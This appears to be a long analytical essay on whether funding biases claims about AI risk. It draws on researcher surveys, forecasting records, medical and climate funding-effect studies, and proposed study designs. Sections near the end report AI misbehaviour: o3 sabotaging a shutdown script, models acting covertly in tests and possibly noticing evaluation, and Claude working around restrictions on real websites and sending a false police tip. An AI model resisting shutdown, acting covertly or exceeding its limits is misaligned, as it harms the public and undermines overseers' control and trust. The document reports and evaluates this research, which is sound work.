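AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group whose funders have included Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds, runs the best-known surveys of AI researchers. In 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and 15% took part, most for a payment of about $50 (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). According to *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026), AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024 with 1,580 researchers, 72% of whom wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority.

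A team at University College London (UCL) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers in the summer of 2024, as part of a project supported by British public research money. The team asked respondents what one thing worried them most about AI, but did not ask for probabilities. Respondents were not paid.

The people whom critics accuse of exaggerating have also been surveyed. In February 2026, before its summit for leaders in existential risk and AI safety, the Centre for Effective Altruism asked attendees about the danger, and 59 agreed to make their answers public. Much of the field depends on donors who share its concerns.

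The last comparison comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022. The institute recruited 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, and rewarded them for accuracy and for persuading one another. Open Philanthropy has been a major funder of the institute. Longterm Wiki gives the tournament's median estimates of the probability that AI causes extinction.

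| Group | Subject of the question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causing extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Median 5% |
| AI researchers, 2024 | The same | More than half gave at least 10% |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | Median 25% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI before 2100 | Median 3% |
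| Superforecasters, 2022 | The same | Median 0.38% |
| UCL's researchers, 2024 | The one thing that most worries them about AI | 3.4% named existential risk |

The leaders gave the highest estimate, as the inflation hypothesis predicts, but their question was also the broadest. Their 25% includes nuclear war and engineered diseases, as well as futures in which people survive but permanently lose power. One of them put the chance of extinction alone below 10%. The tournament's question covered only extinction, and its participants answered before ChatGPT came out, so we should expect their estimates to be lower.

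Wording probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the leaders and other researchers. Few people make a career of preventing a disaster they consider very unlikely, and critics of the leaders' survey complained that the organizers had mostly invited people with the same outlook.

Selection can raise risk estimates a great deal without any grants, as an audience at Harvard shows. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people arriving for an event about AI risk gave a median estimate of about 50% for extinction or severe disempowerment, compared with 5% among the researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. A small change of wording and two more years of AI progress could account for part of that tenfold difference. But most of the audience presumably had no grant to protect, and their estimate was still twice the leaders' figure.

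The leaders' priorities also give some reason to doubt that they were protecting their budgets. On a scale from −2 (spend much less) to +2 (spend much more), they gave an average of −0.14 to the danger of AI itself taking over, which the field was founded to address. They gave +0.78 to the danger of people using AI to seize power. When asked to pick up to three kinds of work that most needed more resources, only 15% included technical AI safety research. But moving to a newer danger can also attract grants.

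### Did the funders shape the AI Impacts surveys?

When AI Impacts released its 2023 survey results, newspapers reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* described the objections that followed. Some researchers suspected that money from effective altruists had influenced the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading them. He thought many took an "AI-doomer" perspective, and some required respondents to assume that someone would eventually build a machine able to outperform people at every task. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam later regretted taking part because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face noted that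 AI Impacts had not invited authors from the main conferences on AI ethics.

Dietterich's refusal shows how a survey could exaggerate concern even if every answer were honest. If sceptics decline the invitation and worried people accept it, the median will be too high. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, describes several checks for this in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have quit over the questions about extinction. In 2022 Grace tried sending invitations with and without the logos of groups known for worrying about AI, and the response rates were similar, though she says this was not a careful experiment.

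The best check uses people who had barely considered the subject. AI Impacts asked respondents how much they had thought about the social effects of machines smarter than people, and those who answered "a little" or "very little" gave the same 5% median as everyone else. The median therefore can't be the result of AI safety enthusiasts answering in large numbers.

This check misses the sceptics who refused to answer. A very small informal poll suggested that about 10% of non-respondents might have not replied because of their opinions. Suppose AI Impacts invites 100 researchers. Fifteen reply, and half of them put the risk at 5% or more. Of the other 85, nine refuse because they think the danger is absurd, and the rest think like the people who replied. If all 100 had answered, about 46% instead of 50% would have put the risk at 5% or more. The survey's median would be slightly too high,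 but the worry would still be common. It would take 50 such refusals to reduce the share to 25%.

Some of the bias goes the other way, because people who had been undergraduates in Asia were less likely to respond, and those who did gave higher estimates than average. One critic has suggested inviting fewer researchers, perhaps 4,000, and paying each of them more, which would be a better test than any of these.

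AI Impacts also tested whether wording mattered by randomly giving respondents one of three versions of its extinction question. The median answer was 5% for the version about AI advances in general and for the version that added a 100-year limit. It was 10% for the third version, which asked only about disasters caused by "human inability to control" advanced AI. These results are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause a disaster, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Respondents were probably giving rough impressions, and the difference between 5% and 10% doesn't mean much.

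Another experiment had a much larger effect. Researchers first told people the odds of some very unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked them to give the risk of extinction as "1 in X". Their answers were nearly a million times lower than under the usual wording. Grace replies that only one study has found this, and that someone who meant a tiny number would type 0% or 1%, not 5%. That is a fair point about AI researchers, who use numbers all day. Still, a survey cannot measure a probability precisely if the way it asks the question can change the answer that much.

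Grace says money for such surveys is easy to find, so she has little reason to please any funder. Much of it also goes to paying respondents, which should reduce bias. This is her own account, but the checks support it, because they showed no sign that worried respondents had produced the headline figure. The funders could more easily have influenced what researchers were asked than how they answered. Even an accurate survey about extinction draws press attention to extinction, and a donor who cared about jobs or surveillance would have funded a survey on those instead.

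### Why 3% doesn't contradict 5%

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) present the UCL result in *What are AI researchers worried about?* as a corrective to the attention that extinction receives. They think AI Impacts undermined its own survey by treating researchers as experts who can predict the future. But their 3% is the share of researchers who named existential risk, not the probability researchers assign to it. Suppose 1,000 researchers all believe that AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction, but all worry most about misinformation, which they can already see. AI Impacts would correctly report a median of 5%, and UCL would correctly report that nobody named existential risk.

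The 3% also depends on how the UCL team sorted the answers. It put "existential risk" (3.4%), "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), unspecified "safety" (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) into separate categories. Together these account for at most 12% of the answers, and less if some answers fell into more than one category. The largest category, malicious use, had 10.6%. Merging would enlarge other categories too, since nearly a quarter of the answers concerned some kind of misuse or overuse. So existential risk is a minority worry among AI researchers, but a more common one than the 3% figure implies.

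On other matters the surveys are fairly consistent. In UCL's survey, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 68% thought good outcomes from very advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, yet 48% of them gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Many researchers apparently think AI will probably turn out well but could be a disaster.

Grace argues that UCL's sample is weaker, with a response rate of 4%. O'Donovan and colleagues give 7.6% because they count everyone who started the survey. UCL emailed 99,516 people, of whom 7,595 started it, but the final analysis used only 4,260 responses (4.3%). AI Impacts' figure of 15% counts everyone who answered any question, and 14% finished. Both samples could be unrepresentative, but the risk is greater for UCL's.

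UCL's results are more useful for comparing people with different employers. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, writes that about 3% of researchers in both universities and companies named existential risk. But company researchers were more likely than university researchers to agree that the public worries too much about AI. Their salaries may have influenced them, or people who think the worry is excessive may be more willing to take company jobs.

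### Concern that came before the money

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, thinks the timeline refutes the theory that AI companies talk about extinction to raise their share price or win favourable rules. In October 2013 Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, took part in a long discussion about superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. At the time, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed, and Amodei did not work in the technology industry. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he told an interviewer he hoped competing organizations could be made to cooperate on safety.

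Alexander is not a neutral judge, since he helped write *AI 2027*, one of the most alarming forecasts of recent years. But readers can check the dates, and shares that Amodei acquired in the 2020s cannot have caused a belief he held in 2013.

Alexander also argues that experts with no stake in the companies are just as worried. His main evidence is AI Impacts' 2024 survey, because most of its respondents were academics. He adds that Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, began warning the public in 2023. Alexander says neither was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton worked at Google until he resigned to speak out. The third winner, Yann LeCun, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticize it, although the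 refusal could have cost him $2 million in shares.

More recent evidence also suggests that the concern extends beyond the companies and their critics. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. Someone could hold that policy preference because of lost jobs or concentrated power, without expecting extinction.

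All this is strong evidence that incentives did not create the beliefs of the people Alexander names. Money might still have sustained those beliefs or affected how loudly people expressed them. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, Alexander is also answering a charge against companies, not one against the nonprofits' donors. By 2013, Yudkowsky's institute had for years relied on donations from people who took its warnings seriously.

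The dates don't rule out a selection effect, and even provide an example of one. A man who worried about superintelligence in 2013 now leads a company worth more than $1 trillion, and newspapers print what he says about the danger. Equally qualified people who weren't worried then had less reason to start a company devoted to AI safety, and fewer donors would pay them to write about it.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with AI safety research were the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning the arguments may make experts worry more, or the experts who bother to learn them may be the ones who already find them plausible. A single survey can't show which explanation is right, because it doesn't show what people believed before they started reading.

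Interviews with specialists have the same problem. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers, 20 of whom called automating AI research one of the gravest risks from AI. The interviewers sought a range of opinions, but they chose people who worked at frontier AI companies or had published on AI that improves itself. Someone who thinks self-improving AI is a fantasy is unlikely to have done either.

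### Predictions that have come due

An unrepresentative group can still be right. By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across these 38 questions, which covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture as well as AI.

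Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. The superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the AI progress that occurred, while the experts had given 24.6%. For example, the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google reached that standard in July 2025.

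If you had no idea which group understood AI better, a single outcome to which one group gave 24.6% and the other 9.7% should raise your confidence in the first group from 50% to about 72%. Further results of the same kind should add less, because fast progress on one AI test makes fast progress on the others likely too. This is moderate evidence in favour of the experts, who were also the more worried of the two.

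Expert forecasts have continued to lag behind events. The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a panel that regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. In early results published in late 2025, experts gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. Spread evenly over 15 years, that is 4% a year. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, found with the company's AI, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026).

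The panel includes both worried and unworried experts, so this doesn't show which group did better. It does suggest that alarm about AI hasn't made experts as a whole overestimate its abilities. The institute has also made an error in its own reports. It asked panellists to predict how the panel would later judge AI progress, but at first presented their answers as the probability of the progress itself. It corrected this after readers objected.

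### How *AI 2027* has fared

The people most worried about AI made bolder predictions. In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and three others published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about the next few years. In it, AI outperforms the best human programmers by March 2027 and is far better than people at everything by the end of that year. In one of the story's two endings, AI then kills nearly everyone.

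The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the forecast AI 2027, graded its predictions for 2025 in early 2026. It estimated roughly that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the forecast pace, while most of the less measurable predictions were on schedule. The forecast was therefore too fast, but much closer than a prediction that AI would stall. At 65% of the forecast pace, the superhuman programmer would arrive about 35 months after publication instead of 23, around March 2028 instead of March 2027.

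In late 2025 the forecasters moved their dates later, which made them easy to criticize but is not what we would expect from people paid to raise alarm. In spring 2026 they moved the dates earlier again, partly because of the evaluator METR's measurements of "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI can complete in about half of its attempts. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of how long this length takes to double from 5.5 months to four, which raises the implied growth over a year from a factor of about 4.5 to a factor of eight.

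By December 2026 AI agents could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they were writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. This is much closer to the scenario in "AI 2027" than most people expected in 2025. But the scenario's most dramatic claims are about 2027 and later, so nobody can check them yet. They will be hard to refute even then, because the forecasters never claimed to be certain of the date. In January 2026 Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, thought superintelligence had a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after 2195.

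The group also wants to change the outcome it is forecasting. In July 2026 it proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). If governments imposed that delay, the group's original dates would be wrong, but this would not show that the forecasters had misjudged the technology.

### Why good forecasts of AI don't settle the danger

So far, the more worried forecasters have been closer to the truth about what AI can do. The superforecasters badly underestimated it, while *AI 2027* overestimated the speed of progress by a smaller margin. This makes it harder to dismiss the worried forecasters as credulous about technology. But a catastrophe requires both powerful AI and people who fail to control it or use it disastrously, and these forecasts barely tested the second condition.

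Suppose a worried forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that someone will build AI powerful enough to take over the world this century, and a 30% chance that a catastrophe follows if they do, which makes 24% overall. An unworried forecaster puts the same chances at 20% and 2%, or 0.4% overall. If someone then builds the AI, the worried forecaster was closer on whether it would be built, and the unworried one should raise the overall estimate from 0.4% to 2%. But the worried forecaster's overall estimate is now 30%, still 15 times as high, and the fact that the AI was built doesn't show which of them is right about the chance of a catastrophe.

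People who agree about AI's abilities can also draw opposite conclusions. In the UCL survey, researchers who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable were more likely than others to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% versus 1%). They were also much more likely to say AI should be developed as quickly as possible.

In the one good test of a dangerous use, the laboratory trial of beginners using chatbots, the less worried superforecasters expected the fewest successes and came closest to the result. Although they were worse than the experts at predicting AI's scores, they were better at predicting what untrained people would achieve with its help. A person could be right about both by expecting AI to be very capable and most things to be difficult in practice.

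How models behave when they can avoid supervision is more relevant to losing control of AI than how they score in mathematics. The break-outs from test environments in the summer of 2026 are examples of such behavior, so they support the worried side more directly than the Riemann hypothesis does. But people could still stop the systems involved. The forecasters mainly disagree about whether people could stop a much more capable system, and none of the questions graded so far has tested that.

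## Comparing published research by funder and against later events

Most people hear about AI dangers through published studies and reports, and funding could bias these even if it changed nobody's beliefs. Medical researchers have compared studies by funder for decades and found a clear funding effect, a statistical link between who paid for a study and what it concluded. Nobody seems to have made this comparison for AI risk, but several well-known claims from groups that study it can be checked against later evidence.

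### Drugs and tobacco

The best-known summary for medicine is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, published in 2017 by Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence. It combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (plausible range 1.17 to 1.37). If 60% of the other studies favoured a drug, we would expect about 76% of the company-sponsored ones to favour it.

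The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on standard quality checks, and better on blinding (hiding who received which treatment), so sloppy methods don't explain the difference. Companies may have tested their drugs against weak competitors or left disappointing trials unpublished. Some of the difference could be innocent, since a company that expects a drug to fail has good reason to abandon it before an expensive trial. However, the conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their own results less often, which a good choice of drugs would not explain.

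AI companies are accused mainly of hiding harm, and the medical evidence on hidden harm is poor. Only four of the papers compared findings about side effects, and the result was too uncertain to show whether sponsors hid them.

Tobacco money had a much larger effect. In *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, Barnes and Bero (1998) examined 106 such articles. Two assessors judged the quality of each article without knowing who wrote it or the purpose of Barnes and Bero's study. Of the 31 articles by people with tobacco industry ties, 29 (94%) concluded that passive smoking was harmless, compared with 10 of the other 75 (13%). After adjusting for quality, topic, year and peer review, Barnes and Bero found that the odds of this conclusion were 88 times as high for articles by people with industry ties.

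That odds ratio sounds more extreme than the percentages because odds ratios grow quickly when nearly everyone in a group agrees. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by companies and 80% of those with mixed funding. The odds ratio is 2.9, although the first percentage is only 1.15 times the second.

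One likely reason for the gap between tobacco and drugs is that researchers running a trial have to count how many patients recovered, whereas someone writing a review can decide which studies to trust. Most reports on AI risk are closer to reviews, so a donor's or employer's views can influence them more easily than they could a trial. Neither study can show whether the money changed anyone's mind or went to people who already agreed.

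### Distortion in a good cause

People can also distort evidence to support a cause they believe in. In *White hat bias*, Cope and Allison (2010) use the term for distortion in the service of "what may be perceived to be righteous ends". They checked how later papers described two studies of sugary drinks and weight, each with mixed results. According to the figures quoted in Lusk's *Do Scientists Mislead?*, 84% of the papers citing the first study exaggerated the evidence that cutting back on the drinks helped, and about 4% understated it. Of those citing the second study, 67% exaggerated the evidence and none understated it.

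These papers described other people's research, so the original studies could have been sound. A warning about AI could become exaggerated in the same way if one team carefully reports that a model deceived its users in 5% of tests and others later write only that the model deceives its users.

The accusers had interests of their own. The American Beverage Association promoted the finding, which was helpful to its members, in *Top obesity researcher charges bias in beverage and breastfeeding articles*. *Incorrect statistical method in parallel-groups RCT led to unsubstantiated conclusions*, a later paper by Allison, Antoine and George on another subject, disclosed that Allison or his university had accepted money from food companies. These interests don't make the citation counts wrong, and anyone can redo the count.

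Catalog of Bias' *White hat bias* gives two later examples. The first is a paper, since retracted, that blamed vaping for heart attacks, many of which had happened before the patients started vaping. The second example is weaker. Of 437 articles citing a trial of the COVID-19 drug remdesivir, 56% mentioned only benefits and 6% only harms. The drug's maker would have welcomed that slant too, so it is hard to attribute to idealism.

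*The Commercial Determinants of Health and Evidence Synthesis (CODES)*, a guide for people who review health research, calls the worry about white hat bias "considerably over-stated" and argues that financial conflicts matter more. It cites research on the harms of sugary drinks in which 93% of industry-related articles reached weak or null conclusions, compared with 18% of independent ones. This gap is good evidence that company money had a large effect. It is weaker evidence against white hat bias, because some independent authors may have overstated the harm, which would also widen the gap.

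### Climate scientists and the "least drama"

Climate scientists, like AI risk groups, have been accused of exaggerating a danger to get attention and grants. *Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) compared forecasts by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, with what happened. The panel's 2001 report projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. Temperatures were within the projected range, though near the top. The IPCC's projections also left out the greenhouse gases that melting permafrost would release, although permafrost holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere.

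The panel's first report, in 1990, projected more warming and a faster rise in sea level than followed. But underestimates were more common in the later reports. Brysse and colleagues call this tendency "erring on the side of least drama" and think the culture of science explains it. Scientists value restraint, so they demand stronger evidence for a dramatic conclusion than for a dull one, and they may also fear being called alarmist.

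RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, argued that the examples show a preference for things scientists can quantify rather than a fear of drama. If so, the IPCC said little about collapsing ice sheets because nobody could model them well. This explanation may fit AI better, because an evaluator that reports only what it can measure will leave out any danger nobody has a test for.

So researchers who believe in a cause don't reliably exaggerate the danger. Many obesity researchers overstated the evidence for theirs, but climate scientists, who had both a cause and grants to protect, more often erred toward caution. We can't infer that AI risk groups exaggerate the danger just because they care about it.

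### What AI research leaves out

The closest equivalents for AI compare topics rather than conclusions. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five leading companies and six American universities, and classed 1,178 as safety or reliability research. They also searched the whole collection for papers about risks that arise once people use AI, such as misinformation, medical errors and manipulation. These made up 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities'.

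That gap is small. If the companies had covered these risks as often as the universities did, they would have published about 93 such papers instead of 67. The difference is clearer within particular topics. Misinformation made up nearly three times as large a share of the universities' papers, while the companies wrote twice as often about accuracy, including facts invented by AI. Customers notice wrong answers, so companies have a commercial reason to study them.

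Strauss and colleagues blame both profit and the influence of people worried about extinction. They think these people drew attention to what a model might do on its own and away from how businesses use it. They can't separate the two causes because they sorted papers by where the authors worked, not by who funded them. Their own funders included the Omidyar Network, which supports work on the present-day harms of technology.

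Universities neglect some of the same subjects. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 and found ten on threats to thinking or mental health and none on people losing skills by relying on AI. They suspect that academics follow the companies' lead, but also point out that such harms are hard to measure and that researchers prefer problems they can make quick progress on.

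*The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020) found that 58% of the 33 AI ethics professors at four universities whose funding was known had taken money from large technology companies. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, 2025) found that 12% of industry-funded AI papers from 2018 to 2022 were highly cited, compared with 4% of those with other funding. Bias in widely read papers would do more damage, but neither study compared papers' conclusions by funder.

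No published study seems to have sorted papers on AI risk by philanthropic funder and compared their conclusions. The best available substitute is to examine prominent claims individually. Later evidence is relevant to several made by the evaluator METR.

### METR's slowdown

METR worries that AI could speed up AI research until people lose control of it. In 2025 it tested whether AI was speeding up programmers. Sixteen experienced developers chose 246 tasks from software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided which tasks they could use AI on. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a plausible range of 2% to 39%. Afterwards, they still believed AI had saved them time.

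This was an awkward result for a group concerned about fast AI progress, but METR published it prominently, and sceptics quoted it for months. In February, METR (2026) reported on a second experiment with 57 developers. AI cut working time by an estimated 18% for the ten who had taken part in the first experiment and by an estimated 4% for the 47 newcomers. The uncertainty range for each estimate included no effect.

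METR warned that these figures were probably too low. Some developers had refused to join because they no longer wanted to work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 20%. If the developer keeps three of those four tasks out of the experiment, the measured saving will be only about 7%.

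METR had good reasons to discount a reassuring result, and it released the data, although a critic might object that SecureBio also found reasons to discount one after the biology trial. TFD (2026) used METR's data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* to estimate an overall time saving of 6%, rising to 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to help a lot. Even the higher figure is modest, though neither estimate can include the tasks developers never submitted. METR also cautioned that developers' own reports of huge time savings are unreliable, which a group trying only to raise alarm would have had little reason to add.

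### How long a task AI can finish

METR's most influential measurement is the time horizon, which the forecast *AI 2027* drew on. In March 2025 METR found that the best model had a time horizon of about an hour, meaning that it succeeded about half the time on tasks that take people that long. METR also reported that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, with signs of faster growth since 2024.

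Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that the time a task takes people is a poor measure of its difficulty for AI, and that success half the time is an arbitrary standard. If METR had required success in 80% of attempts, the horizon would have been much shorter, about 15 minutes. METR's tasks were also tidier than most real work, because a computer had to score them.

METR itself found evidence for that last criticism. In August 2025 it gave 18 real programming tasks to an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model with the one-hour horizon. The agent's code passed the automated tests 38% of the time, but none of the code METR inspected was good enough to use without changes.

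The measurement has done well as a forecast so far. Claude Opus 4.5 came out nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Doubling every seven months would have given it a horizon of about two hours and 24 minutes, and doubling every four months, four hours and 41 minutes. METR's estimate was four hours and 49 minutes. The estimate's range, from under two hours to over 20, included both forecasts, so this is weak evidence that growth had sped up but better evidence that METR's headline rate was not inflated.

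The critics and METR were partly talking about different things. METR's time horizon tracked how fast AI was improving, but people who took a one-hour time horizon to mean that AI could replace an hour of a programmer's work got an exaggerated idea of what it could do in 2025. METR's own trial, which found that programmers worked more slowly when using models from the same period, should have corrected that impression.

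### Is AI scheming?

Claims that AI models scheme, meaning they secretly pursue goals their users don't share, are harder to check because they depend on how researchers interpret what a model does. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (July 2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, most of them at Britain's AI Security Institute, criticized this research and compared it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers were fond of their animals and excited by stories of clever signing, but later analysis of recordings suggested that one famous chimpanzee, Nim, had mostly been copying his trainers.

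Summerfield and colleagues thought that studies of scheming relied too heavily on striking anecdotes, often lacked control conditions, and used words like "wants" and "pretends" without a theory to justify them. In one much-repeated anecdote, GPT-4 hired a person online to solve a test meant to keep out bots, and falsely claimed to be visually impaired. People who repeated it often left out how much a researcher had helped. The critics also worried that many of the people running these studies already believed AI was dangerous. But the critics' own institute exists to study AI's dangers, so they had no obvious interest in dismissing those dangers, and they thought the risk deserved better experiments.

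A dispute that same summer showed how much a control can matter. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported that OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged a script meant to shut it down mid-task. Two researchers at Google DeepMind, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, suspected that the models were confused about which instruction took priority. When they told the models plainly that allowing shutdown came first, the sabotage stopped. Palisade then ran more tests with clearer instructions and a wider range of models. Sabotage became rarer in many cases, but some models still resisted shutdown.

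The nonprofit reported the more alarming result and the company's researchers the more reassuring one, as their funding would lead one to expect. Each side could still rerun the other's experiment, and the exchange showed that confusion explained much of the behaviour but not all of it.

Other researchers have measured rates instead of relying on anecdotes. In September 2025, Apollo Research, an evaluator that specializes in scheming, worked with OpenAI to measure how often models acted covertly across more than 180 test environments. Special training cut o3's rate from 13% to 0.4%, though the researchers warned that part of the fall might have come from models realizing they were being tested. Others can compare these rates, but the rates don't show why a model acted covertly.

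### Claude on real websites

A common objection to such experiments, that researchers invent the situations, doesn't apply to the incidents Anthropic (October 2026) described in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases it worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

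In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police system marked the tip as spam. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

These incidents support the narrower claim that AI agents sometimes get around limits when nobody intends them to, but they don't show that Claude had a hidden goal. A model may go around an obstacle to finish a task without any plan to deceive, and it may do harm by mistaking a real website for part of a test. Summerfield and colleagues' advice to describe what a model did before guessing at its motives is still sound.

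The delay also matters for the question of funding because, for two months, only Anthropic could have explained where the tip came from. The company did publish an embarrassing report about its own product, which counts against simple concealment. But if it had never looked, or had kept quiet, outside researchers would probably not have found out, and any count of real incidents would have been too low.

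### A study that could measure the effect

Individual cases can't settle how funding affects claims about AI, because anyone can choose cases that support their view. A better study would start by collecting every public claim about AI's dangers made over a fixed period by AI companies, by organizations that depend on donors worried about AI, and by universities and institutes funded by neither.

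The results of a comparison by funder would depend on which publications it included. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 papers and found that most dealt with practical engineering problems, such as errors caused by noisy data. But they drew mainly on peer-reviewed work, so they left out most preprints and all the online forums where people worried about extinction publish much of their thinking. A study of funding would need to include those sources, as well as company reports and testimony to legislatures.

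Finding out who funded each paper would take real work. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* found that 49% of 295 papers had ties to technology companies that their authors should have disclosed, but a reader could have spotted only 20% from the papers themselves. Of the papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had such ties. The people tracing the funding should work separately from those judging the claims.

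The judges would see each claim with the names and funders removed, as Barnes and Bero's assessors did. Two of them would independently record the predicted outcome, its deadline, and its stated probability. They would then guess the funder, to check whether it was still recognizable. Claims with no stated probability would go into a separate group. Using AI judges would be cheaper but risky. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) reports that some companies' models play down controversies about their makers, in ways undetectable in normal use.

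A third team would decide which predictions came true. Suppose donor-funded groups made 200 predictions with an average probability of 30%, and 20% came true. They would have overstated the danger by ten percentage points. If the predictions were independent, luck would typically account for only about three points. But many would depend on the same advances in AI. If they depended on only 20 separate developments, luck could easily account for nine points, and a gap of ten would be weak evidence of exaggeration. The study would therefore need to compare groups that had answered the same questions at about the same time.

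The researchers could compare each organization's claims before and after its first large grant to see whether the funding changed its views or the funder chose it for views it already held. They would also have to look for cases where organizations said nothing, which a collection of claims can't reveal. They could start from known events, such as the October incidents, and check what each organization with access to the relevant models had said beforehand and how long it took to speak afterwards.

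Such a study could start with claims from 2023 to 2025, many of which can now be checked. It would work best for predictions about what AI can do and how people misuse it. Predictions of disaster are harder to score, because a warning may prompt people to prevent what it predicted. The study would have to leave out predictions of extinction.

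## Experiments: which institutional designs reduce biased reporting

Comparing past claims by funder could show how large a bias is, but learning how to reduce it requires experiments that change how experts are chosen, paid or checked and test whether their reports become more accurate. Economists have run such experiments with pollution auditors in India, and psychologists have run them with students guessing the value of jars of coins, but nobody seems to have run one with AI evaluators.

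### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its dirtier factories to submit a pollution audit every year. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported illegal pollution could expect to lose the customer. The state barred audit firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports. Even so, factories, auditors and the regulator all agreed that the audits were unreliable.

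With the regulator's help, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system on 473 factories around Gujarat's two largest cities. They randomly assigned 233 factories to the new system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 in the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
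- Auditors received a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund, and nothing from the factory.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

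Under the old system, factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a full audit cost about 40,000 to carry out, according to J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*. At that price, many auditors probably skipped some of the measurements.

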